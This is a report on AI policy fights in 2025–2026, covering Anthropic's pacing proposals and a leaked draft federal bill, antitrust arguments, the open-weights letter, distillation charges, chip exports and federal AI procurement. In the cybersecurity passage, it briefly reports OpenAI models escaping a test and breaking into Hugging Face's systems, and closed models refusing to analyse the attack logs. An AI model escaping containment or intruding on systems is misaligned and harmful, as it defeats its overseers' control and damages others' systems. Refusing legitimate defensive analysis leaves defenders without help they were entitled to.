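2. Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. The United States and its allies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China.

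OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, as Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reported within days.

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a broader power to pace the frontier. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The speed limit would be a waiting period between training a model and using it to improve later ones. Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days for the law and imposed 14 days on Anthropic for the time being, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), which cites Reuters.

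| Measure | Whom it covers | Main duties | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Developers that spend over $100 million training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Safety protocols, shutdown capability, outside audits | Asked for amendments, then gave cautious approval |
| SB 53, California (signed 2025) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Endorsed |
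| RAISE Act, New York (signed 2025, later amended) | Mainly frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | Criticised an early version, later supported |
| Draft federal bill (leaked October 2026) | Frontier developers | Periodic outside evaluations; government may ask a court to block a model | Wrote it |
| Outline in Part 2 (November 2026) | Frontier developers | Risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a 60- to 90-day wait | Proposed |

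### How a rule can raise rivals' costs

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out the mechanism behind Sacks's charge in their 1983 paper "Raising Rivals' Costs". A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. As they raise their prices, shrink or close, the company can charge more, and it gains if its price rises by more than its own cost per unit sold.

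Fixed costs are especially useful for shutting out smaller rivals. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $10 million a year on tests, paperwork and lawyers. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a company with $100 million would spend 10%. Exempting companies with revenue below $500 million would free the smaller company from this cost, and the smallest company still covered would spend 2%. So where the threshold is set can matter more than how strict the rule is.

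Rules can shut out rivals through delay as well as expense. A rich company can wait three months for a regulator's approval, but a start-up that is running out of money may not survive the wait. A company can also lobby to make its own practices mandatory. It has already paid for them, so only its competitors would face a new cost.

If Anthropic were trying to shut out rivals, it would probably favour low thresholds, licensing, and duties that it already performs and others don't. It would probably also oppose exemptions for small companies and any rule that would burden the leading company most.

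### Checking the charge against the state laws

The thresholds in the state legislation are too high to support the charge that safety-oriented labs want rules that would shut out start-ups. SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. SB 53 instead uses a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, which has a similar effect. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train AI, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, so reaching the threshold takes about 70 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at $2 an hour. Newer chips lower this cost, so a fixed threshold will gradually cover less wealthy developers, but few companies that can spend such sums are start-ups in the ordinary sense.

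The revenue test in SB 53 even helps some of Anthropic's potential rivals. Safe Superintelligence, a lab started by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. A lab like that could train a frontier model and still have much lighter duties under the law than Anthropic. Anyone trying to protect Anthropic from new competitors would have based the heavier duties on computing power or funding rather than revenue.

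In June 2025 Anthropic's Clark also objected to one of these laws, New York's RAISE Act, on behalf of small companies. He said an early version could impose multimillion-dollar fines for technical infractions, which he called a real risk to smaller companies. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that it did not apply to them. Clark may have cited small companies to further Anthropic's own objections, as large companies often do. Even so, a company that wanted the law to hurt start-ups would have had little reason to raise the point.

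As predicted, SB 53 made compulsory what Anthropic already did, since the company had published its own safety policy in 2023. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published comparable policies by the time the law passed, so the additional cost to them was small too. The maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation is also negligible for these companies, so the law could not drive a serious competitor out of the market.

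OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, although they were the incumbents it would supposedly have protected from rivals. They may have misjudged their interests, but more likely they expected the bill to cost them more than it would bring in.

Sacks's claim about Anthropic's influence was also exaggerated. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, on subjects including deepfakes, hiring and children's use of chatbots. Amodei's June essay names three state laws that Anthropic supported. As for the charge of fear-mongering, Amodei did not invent his fears to sell Claude, though they may since have become good for business. He was working on the risks of AI in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed.

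### Why the 2026 proposals are harder to judge

The charge is more plausible for the rules Anthropic began asking for in June 2026. Publishing a safety plan takes little work, but getting a model through tests and audits before release could take months, and the delay would hurt a small lab more. Amodei himself draws a comparison with aviation, where two companies dominate the market for large airliners. Designing an aircraft costs so much that the industry would have few manufacturers anyway, but strict certification probably makes entry harder.

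Sacks objected to a proposed threshold based on computing power, saying that safeguards for advanced systems could burden smaller companies and independent developers more heavily, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. Whether he is right depends mostly on which developers Congress decides to cover. With a revenue exemption like California's, his objection would be much weaker. Without one, even a well-designed safety test could be a barrier to entry, and people who think the test is necessary would have to accept some loss of competition.

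The power to reverse a release raises a separate problem for open-weight developers. Anthropic can withdraw a model because customers reach it through the company's own servers, but a developer that has let the public download its model cannot get the copies back. This puts open-weight developers of any size at a disadvantage. The disadvantage would exist even if Anthropic had no commercial motive, because a dangerous model is harder to contain once thousands of people have copies.

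The speed limit could work against Anthropic. The company's voluntary wait applies only to models that advance the frontier. If Congress wrote the law the same way, the leading lab would have to wait before using its best model in research, while labs further behind could keep using theirs. Amodei says in Part 2 that the gap between American frontier labs is rarely more than a few months. A 90-day wait could use up much of the leader's advantage.

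A limit that covered every frontier lab equally would favor the leader, since it would also slow the companies trying to overtake it. Amodei's September essay gives some support to this suspicion, as he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. An agreement among competitors to slow down their products is also the kind antitrust law is meant to prevent, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

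Altman's and Musk's approval does not settle which of these readings is right. It suggests that the plan was not designed to cripple Anthropic's closest competitors, since two of them, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, would be unlikely to welcome such a plan. But it is weaker evidence against a cartel, because all three companies could benefit from an agreement that kept everyone else behind them.

### The leaked federal bill

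On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed it was genuine and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each frontier lab. The labs could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report any imminent danger they found. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model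 escaping its developer's control.

The procedure would make blocking a model even harder. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that Commerce would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case. The judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and noted that it did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.

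Evaluators could also certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them or define what counted as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome inspections. Auditors paid by the companies they audit have an incentive to do that, and little would stop them without a minimum standard.

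Anthropic's draft would have overridden the state laws on frontier AI that the company had helped to pass. Other proposals in Congress would have done the same. A bipartisan House draft from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Anthropic's draft went further by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop. Hashim did find some improvements on the House bill, including better provisions on security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

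This draft is hard to reconcile with the essay Amodei had published in June, in which he wanted proof that models met a high standard, as is required for aircraft. The draft would instead make the government prove that a model was about to cause a disaster.

In Anthropic's defense, Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that his team had put the company's published ideas into legislative language because policymakers wanted to see them as a bill. He said the text did not include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas about pacing were so new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduced the statement and found it inadequate. He argued that a draft from a leading lab gives legislators a starting point for negotiation, so Anthropic appeared content with terms it should have rejected. Cimino also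 called the preemption language "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

On 7 December Amodei said that he had not read the text. According to EconoTimes, he said that his staff had gone beyond their task by turning a set of concepts into a complete document, and that the language on preemption was too broad. He also said that Anthropic's position had not changed. He had already opposed broad preemption in Part 2, where he wrote that federal law should mainly be a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm they carelessly cause. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these passages and agrees with them in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

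A spokesperson had endorsed the draft bill in October as Anthropic's policy, though Amodei may plausibly not have read it. Some of the objectionable parts were deliberate choices, such as giving judges the final decision and letting evaluators certify themselves. The draft is better evidence than Amodei's later essay of what Anthropic's lobbyists thought worth asking for in private. The essay better reflects what he wants to be known for.

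The draft bill shows a different kind of self-interest from the one Sacks alleged when he accused Anthropic of seeking rules too burdensome for small companies. It would have placed light requirements on every company, including OpenAI and Google, and would mainly have benefited frontier labs that feared the government. Anthropic had particular reason for fear after its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Hashim thinks this fear explains the draft, and it explains the courts' role in the bill much better than a plan to exclude rivals would.

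### Critics who think Anthropic wants too little

A month after the leak, Anthropic's opponents united behind *The MisAnthropic Statement*, released on 18 November 2026 as the company prepared to go public. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that the company itself warns about. It also says Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its promises and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Frank (2026) reports in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* that about 430 people had signed by the following evening.

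The signatories agree on very little else. They include Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Others are Émile Torres, a prominent critic of both movements, Tim Estes, who chairs the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, and several winners of Nobel Prizes and Fields Medals. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, attributed this breadth to wording so vague that almost anyone could accept it.

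An accelerationist can take "self-serving regulation" to mean that Anthropic wants rules strict enough to crush start-ups, while a safety campaigner can take it to mean that the company wants rules weak enough to leave it alone. Either kind of rule would serve Anthropic, but one law could hardly do both. The statement therefore shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but not which kind of rule it seeks.

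Some signatories also compete with Anthropic or run businesses with different interests. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI before starting another AI company. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had "joined" the coalition. The only contact addresses on the coalition statement's website belong to the nonprofit, which suggests it did more than join. None of this makes the criticism wrong, and most signatories are academics, writers and campaigners with no AI company to promote.

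Parts of the statement are well founded. Anthropic loosened its core safety policy, and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said this signaled that the company was "open for business". Amodei concedes in Part 2 that being in front speeds up the field. However, nobody can measure what the industry would have done without Anthropic.

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, objects to letting Amodei set the terms, including the pace of AI development. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and grants for the sake of argument that Amodei's fear may be sincere. But Anthropic was leading the race, preparing to sell shares, and promoting a potential market of $30 trillion, and Karpf sees no reason to let such an industry police itself.

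Karpf's objection applies most directly to the steps Anthropic has taken alone, because a company can withdraw a voluntary promise. It applies less to the November outline, which would put limits into federal law. But the leaked draft gives his argument some support here too, because the detailed rules Anthropic wrote for its own regulator left that regulator unable to set standards.

The voluntary steps are a real burden on Anthropic, which delayed the first large stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, and began moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, still found the 14-day wait almost absurdly short, comparing it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving towards a cliff in fog.

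Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability. Six voluntary waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, and less in practice because researchers can do other work in the meantime. That is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wrote in September the world could use. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, which comes close, but only a law would impose them on every American lab. Investors did not seem alarmed by the voluntary 14-day wait. Anthropic had gone public by then, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced it.

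## Do positions on open models and chip exports follow business interests?

How a company makes money helps predict its position on open-weight models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Firms that sell chips and other hardware gain from every additional model, whoever builds it. OpenAI and Anthropic earn money from models that only they control, so free alternatives could force them to lower their prices. Nvidia and Anthropic also have different interests in chip exports, because Nvidia sells processors that Chinese labs want and Anthropic competes with those labs.

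### The open-weights letter

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model came close to the best American ones, and anyone could download it for free. Four days later, the press reported that the Trump administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also threatened sanctions against developers that had stolen American technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026).

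On 24 July Nvidia published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in which 25 signatories urged Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". In the letter, which does not mention China, they argued that open weights let start-ups and universities use advanced AI cheaply, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They conceded that developers lose control of a model once they release it, but thought openness would still improve security because more people could find and fix flaws.

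The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. Tom's Hardware pointed out that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model, though Microsoft does resell OpenAI's. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) credits Microsoft with shepherding the letter. But the public face of the campaign was Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who promoted it in his first post on X.

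Nvidia has a particular reason to favour open models. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and the frontier labs are trying to depend less on Nvidia, but a hospital or bank that runs a downloaded model on its own servers doesn't design chips and will probably buy Nvidia's. Companies that build products on other developers' models also benefit. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026), Michele Catasta, the president of the coding company Replit, said that Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices. Andreessen Horowitz invests in many such companies and has backed two of the open-model developers that signed, Mistral and Black Forest Labs. Horowitz made the case for open models himself two days later in *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), a podcast episode that also covered what would happen if a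 few labs came to dominate AI.

OpenAI and Google were not among the first signatories of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), but signed over the following weekend. By 3 August, Microsoft's page for it listed more than 270 companies and organisations, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared government interference more than it feared free competitors. The administration had just forced two Anthropic models off the market for several weeks, and a government that could ban Moonshot's models might also delay OpenAI's. That is a plausible commercial motive, but OpenAI also had little to lose by signing. The letter did not ask the company to release anything, and it was being criticized for not signing.

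### Anthropic's refusal

David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science council, objected on his podcast to treating Chinese open models as tainted by intellectual property theft, and said Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". He argued that this would hurt American developers who had built on those models, such as the coding start-up Cursor and Thinking Machines, a lab led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). Sacks had an interest too, since cheap models lower costs for the kind of software companies he has invested in.

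Dario Amodei replied on 27 July, in a post on Anthropic's website, that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He accepted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. In his view, a ban would not stop the Chinese army from using a secretly trained model, or stop criminals, who are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

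Amodei asked for three other measures:

1. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
2. It should deter industrial-scale distillation, the large-scale training of models on a competitor's outputs.
3. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety testing before release.

He agreed with the letter on access, competition and customer control. His main objection was to its claims about safety. He thought it at least as likely that wide access to powerful models would help attackers more than defenders, especially in biology, where someone might make a virus quickly but a vaccination campaign takes years.

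The evidence on cyberattacks supports parts of both arguments. When OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems that month, Hugging Face asked commercial closed models to analyse the attack logs. The closed models refused on security grounds, so the company used open models on its own machines, according to Axios. This illustrates the defensive value the signatories described. However, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that users could strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese open model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. An American developer had found that model about as good as Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building complete cyber exploits.

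Opposing a ban went against Anthropic's immediate commercial interest, because American companies that lost access to Chinese models would have needed replacements. But Amodei published his post after several days of criticism, and supporting a ban would have angered many of Anthropic's customers. The measures he proposed instead would also restrain competitors. Masnick (2026) complained in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the company wanted to outlaw whatever made open-weight models good. Masnick exaggerates, since safety tests would apply to Claude too, but fewer chips and less distillation would make Chinese models worse or more expensive.

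### Did Chinese labs copy American models?

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, saves the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. This takes far less computing power than building the same abilities from scratch. Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about copying a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use.

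According to Just Security, Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, so each one might have looked like the account of a busy legitimate user. OpenAI and Google described similar efforts against their models.

The government repeated the accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop quotes their conclusion that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The agencies also thought the Chinese government probably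 knew about it, according to the Associated Press (2026).

China's commerce ministry had already rejected the accusation over Kimi K3. According to the introduction to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but argued that developers in both countries commonly use distillation. Both claims can be true if Chinese labs distil only their own models, but the three agencies' findings make that hard to believe.

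It is less clear how much of China's progress came from distillation. A count of exchanges shows that labs tried to copy a model, but it doesn't measure how much their own models improved. Amodei claims only that distillation can bring Chinese labs to within a few months of the American frontier, not level with it. No court has settled the matter. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

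Anthropic's critics say it is in an awkward position to accuse others because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026). The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it has no bearing on whether the accounts were fraudulent.

The open letter defended distillation as a normal technique and called for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying. Amodei said he wanted the same measure. Anthropic and the signatories therefore agreed, in their stated positions, about distillation and about a ban. They disagreed about mandatory testing and the letter's claims about safety.

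### The American companies using Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a seven-month investigation into why American businesses use Chinese open models. Their staff obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb used customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. It also reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that cost at least $5,000 each to run. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of them, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months.

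The chairmen compared this dependence to the spread of telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove from American networks. The comparison holds for the cost of replacement but is weaker for control, because Airbnb ran its Qwen models on servers in the United States, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one. If Beijing stopped new releases, both could keep using the copies they had. The remaining dangers are hidden flaws in those copies and dependence on China for better models.

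*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also wanted the United States to build its own open models, because they found that American developers offered nothing as good at the same price. Nvidia, which already makes an open model, would be an obvious beneficiary. Its Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 47.7 on an index where Moonshot's older Kimi K2.6 scored 53.9.

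DoorDash had signed the open-weights letter by early August. It runs 25 families of Chinese models, so it has good reason to oppose a ban on them. Airbnb and Anysphere, whose investors include Andreessen Horowitz, were not on the list of signatories.

### Should American companies sell chips to China?

Huang argues that export controls help Chinese chip makers. He says that if Chinese developers cannot buy Nvidia's processors, they will write their software for Huawei's, and Huawei will use its protected home market to improve its chips and then compete abroad. He also argues that sales to China pay for American research. China provided about $17 billion of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year, or 13% of the total, and Huang has called the country a $50 billion opportunity.

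Amodei bases his opposition to selling advanced chips to China on the scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve predictably with more computing power. China can make only a limited number of these chips, so he expects it to remain behind unless American companies supply more. In his view, selling them would give up the main American advantage, and at Davos in January 2026 he compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

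Which argument is right depends on what limits China's own chip production. If Huawei lacks customers, Nvidia's sales could hold it back by taking customers away. If Huawei lacks the machines and factories to make more good chips, it will sell everything it can produce anyway, and each Nvidia chip adds to China's total. American controls on chipmaking equipment make a shortage of manufacturing capacity the more likely limit in the short run. Over a decade, Huang's argument looks stronger, because a large domestic market gives Chinese firms the money and motive to solve their manufacturing problems.

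The US government changed its policy on chip exports to China several times in 2025. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit within the export limits that the Biden administration set in 2023. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and the company warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. The order came soon after Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago that reportedly cost $1 million a head. In July he met Trump at the White House, and within days Nvidia announced that the government would grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

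Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws, which the company denied, and Nvidia did not get the large orders it had hoped for. This exposed a problem with Huang's argument, since Nvidia can make Chinese developers dependent on its products only if their government lets them buy enough of them.

On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% share. The H200 has more than six times the raw computing power of the H20, so this was a much larger concession. The Commerce Department's rules, issued in January 2026, required chips to be tested in the United States and limited sales to China to half the volume sold to American customers. In late February Nvidia told investors that it had not yet earned any revenue from the policy and did not know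 whether Beijing would allow the chips in. Huang said in March that Chinese orders had arrived and that Nvidia was restarting production.

Trump's officials defended the sales partly as a way to create dependence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Sixteen months later, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, accused Beijing of the same strategy. Either strategy works only if customers find it hard to leave a technology they have built on, which is probably truer of Nvidia's chips and software than of AI models that companies can swap.

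### Who lobbied whom

Nvidia relied heavily on Huang's access to Trump. Huang also lobbied Congress against the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chip companies to serve American buyers before exporting advanced chips to China. On 3 December 2025 he met Trump and Republican senators, and told reporters that it would harm the United States. Congress left the act out of that year's defence bill, and Trump announced the H200 decision a few days later.

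The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft publicly supported the GAIN AI Act and that Amazon's cloud division had told Senate staff it did too. Both companies buy very large numbers of chips, and the act would have moved them ahead of Chinese customers in the queue. Earlier that year, Microsoft had opposed the "diffusion rule", a Biden policy that limited chip exports to most countries and would have constrained Microsoft's own data centres abroad. Microsoft's business interests explain both positions, though national security could justify either one.

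Anthropic supported the diffusion rule and asked the government to strengthen it. In an April 2025 post, it cited smugglers who had hidden chips in fake pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales" and said American firms should focus on innovation. In May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule.

### How often interests predict positions

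The predictions below follow two rules. A company should favour open models if it sells the chips, computing or services that people use with them, and should want limits on them if it makes most of its money selling closed models. It should favour chip exports if it sells chips to China, and export controls if it buys scarce chips or competes with Chinese labs.

| Company | Main business | Open models: prediction | Open models: position | Chip exports: prediction | Chip exports: position |
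|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips | Support | Led the letter | Sell to China | Sell to China |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | Support | Signed at once | Controls | Backed the GAIN AI Act |
| Amazon | Retail and cloud computing | Support | Signed later | Controls | Backed the GAIN AI Act privately |
| Meta | Advertising | Support | Signed at once | Controls | No public position on the GAIN AI Act |
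| Google | Advertising, cloud computing and closed models | Unclear | Signed later | Controls | No public position on the GAIN AI Act |
| OpenAI | Closed models | Limits | Signed later | Controls | Mixed; Altman has doubted that controls work |
| Anthropic | Closed models | Limits | Did not sign; opposes a ban but wants tests and action on distillation | Controls | Controls |

Eight of the 14 positions match the prediction. OpenAI's signature contradicts it, and Anthropic's position on open models only partly fits. The other four cannot test it because either the company's interest or its position is unclear.

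The eight matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because it is easy to find an interest that fits once a company's position is known. Amazon, for example, sells computing power for running any model, which gives it a reason to support the letter. But State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) points out that Amazon was also Anthropic's largest investor. If Amazon had refused to sign, critics would surely have cited that investment as the reason.

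Nvidia, which sells chips to Anthropic, also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in the company. Two months later, Amodei made his remark about North Korea. If Anthropic cared only about money, it might have been more polite to an investor and supplier, though controls that hold back Chinese competitors could be worth more to it than Nvidia's goodwill.

### Why a match does not prove insincerity

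People often choose a business because of what they already believe. Someone who thinks powerful models are dangerous will probably keep their model weights private and sell access. Someone who thinks open software benefits everyone may start a company like Hugging Face. Both will later lobby for policies that help their companies, but their business interests came from their beliefs.

This defence works better for Anthropic than for Nvidia. Amodei was working on AI risks years before he had a model to sell, whereas Nvidia had sold chips for decades before anyone proposed keeping its AI processors out of China. Huang may still believe his argument, but his business can't have resulted from it.

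A company's position is better evidence of sincerity when it costs the company money. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they were based, and Amodei says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The ban also had some commercial value because it made Claude harder for Chinese labs to copy, but Anthropic lost sales in exchange for that uncertain benefit.

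A company's change of position can also suggest whether its views follow its business interests. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to share its research, and became more secretive as its models became more valuable. It cited safety, but competition also gave it a reason to share less. When Meta's Mark Zuckerberg defended open models in 2024, he was unusually direct about the company's interests, explaining that releasing models did not undercut its revenue because selling access to them was not its business. A year later, as Meta spent heavily on a new lab to build "superintelligence", he wrote that it would have to be careful about what it released.

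## Which companies hold the defence and federal AI business?

Palantir holds an Army agreement worth up to $10 billion, and the weapons maker Anduril holds one worth up to $20 billion. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle provide most of the Pentagon's commercial cloud computing. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI supply frontier models, as Anthropic did until the Pentagon decided to exclude it in early 2026. The frontier-model contracts are by far the smallest, but they have caused the most public conflict.

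Outsiders cannot work out what the government spends on AI in total. Intelligence agencies keep much of their spending secret, and AI is often only one component of a drone or a logistics system. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) found that the Pentagon had earmarked more than $5.8 billion for nine prominent AI firms in the last fiscal year. That is about 0.6% of a defence budget of nearly $1 trillion.

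### How the government buys AI

An agency can contract directly with an AI company. The contract usually sets a ceiling on what the agency may spend, and the agency often spends far less. Anthropic described its July 2025 Pentagon award as a two-year prototype "other transaction agreement" with a $200 million ceiling.

Other transaction agreements are exempt from the standard contracting regulations and from the law that requires competition. NASA first used them in the 1950s. They became much more attractive to Silicon Valley after the 2016 defence authorisation act let the Pentagon turn a successful prototype directly into a production contract. The Pentagon made about 1,700 such awards in 2019 and 7,400, worth $18 billion, in 2024. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them a preferred way to buy software.

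The speed of these agreements suits start-ups, and both Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz have urged the government to use them more. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon purchasing under Barack Obama, also encouraged their use in some cases. But he told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that they are a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals, and that a badly written one makes it hard to hold a contractor to account. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department did not know how many it had signed or what they were worth. The agreements do not appear in the database that journalists normally use to look up federal contracts, so the public often learns little beyond an agreement's maximum value.

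AI companies also sell through cloud and defence firms that already have government customers. Since March 2025, the military has used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners, including Palantir and Amazon, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The design company Figma also sold federal agencies AI features built on Claude, and it warned investors in May 2026 that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic could hurt those sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026).

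An AI product needs security approval no matter who sells it. The Pentagon grades computer systems by "impact level". Level 5 is the highest for sensitive but unclassified data, and levels 6 and 7 cover classified networks. Anthropic won approval for levels 4 and 5 in June 2025. Its clearance to support top secret projects took 18 months of vetting, a wait that is a more serious obstacle for a start-up than California's SB 53.

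Civilian agencies got frontier models for almost nothing. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered theirs for $1 through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government. Google then asked for 47 cents per agency, and xAI for 42 cents. Anthropic's offer covered Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch. At these prices the labs lose money on every user, but they get civil servants used to their products before the offers expire. The GSA partly protected itself by taking several models, since an agency that relies on a single model will struggle to negotiate the full price.

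### The order against "woke AI"

Trump had already attached a political condition to these purchases. On 23 July 2025 he signed Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, according to *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI laws. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) explains that the order gave the White House budget office 120 days to write guidance and agencies another 90 days to adopt procedures, and required contracts for language models to include the principles.

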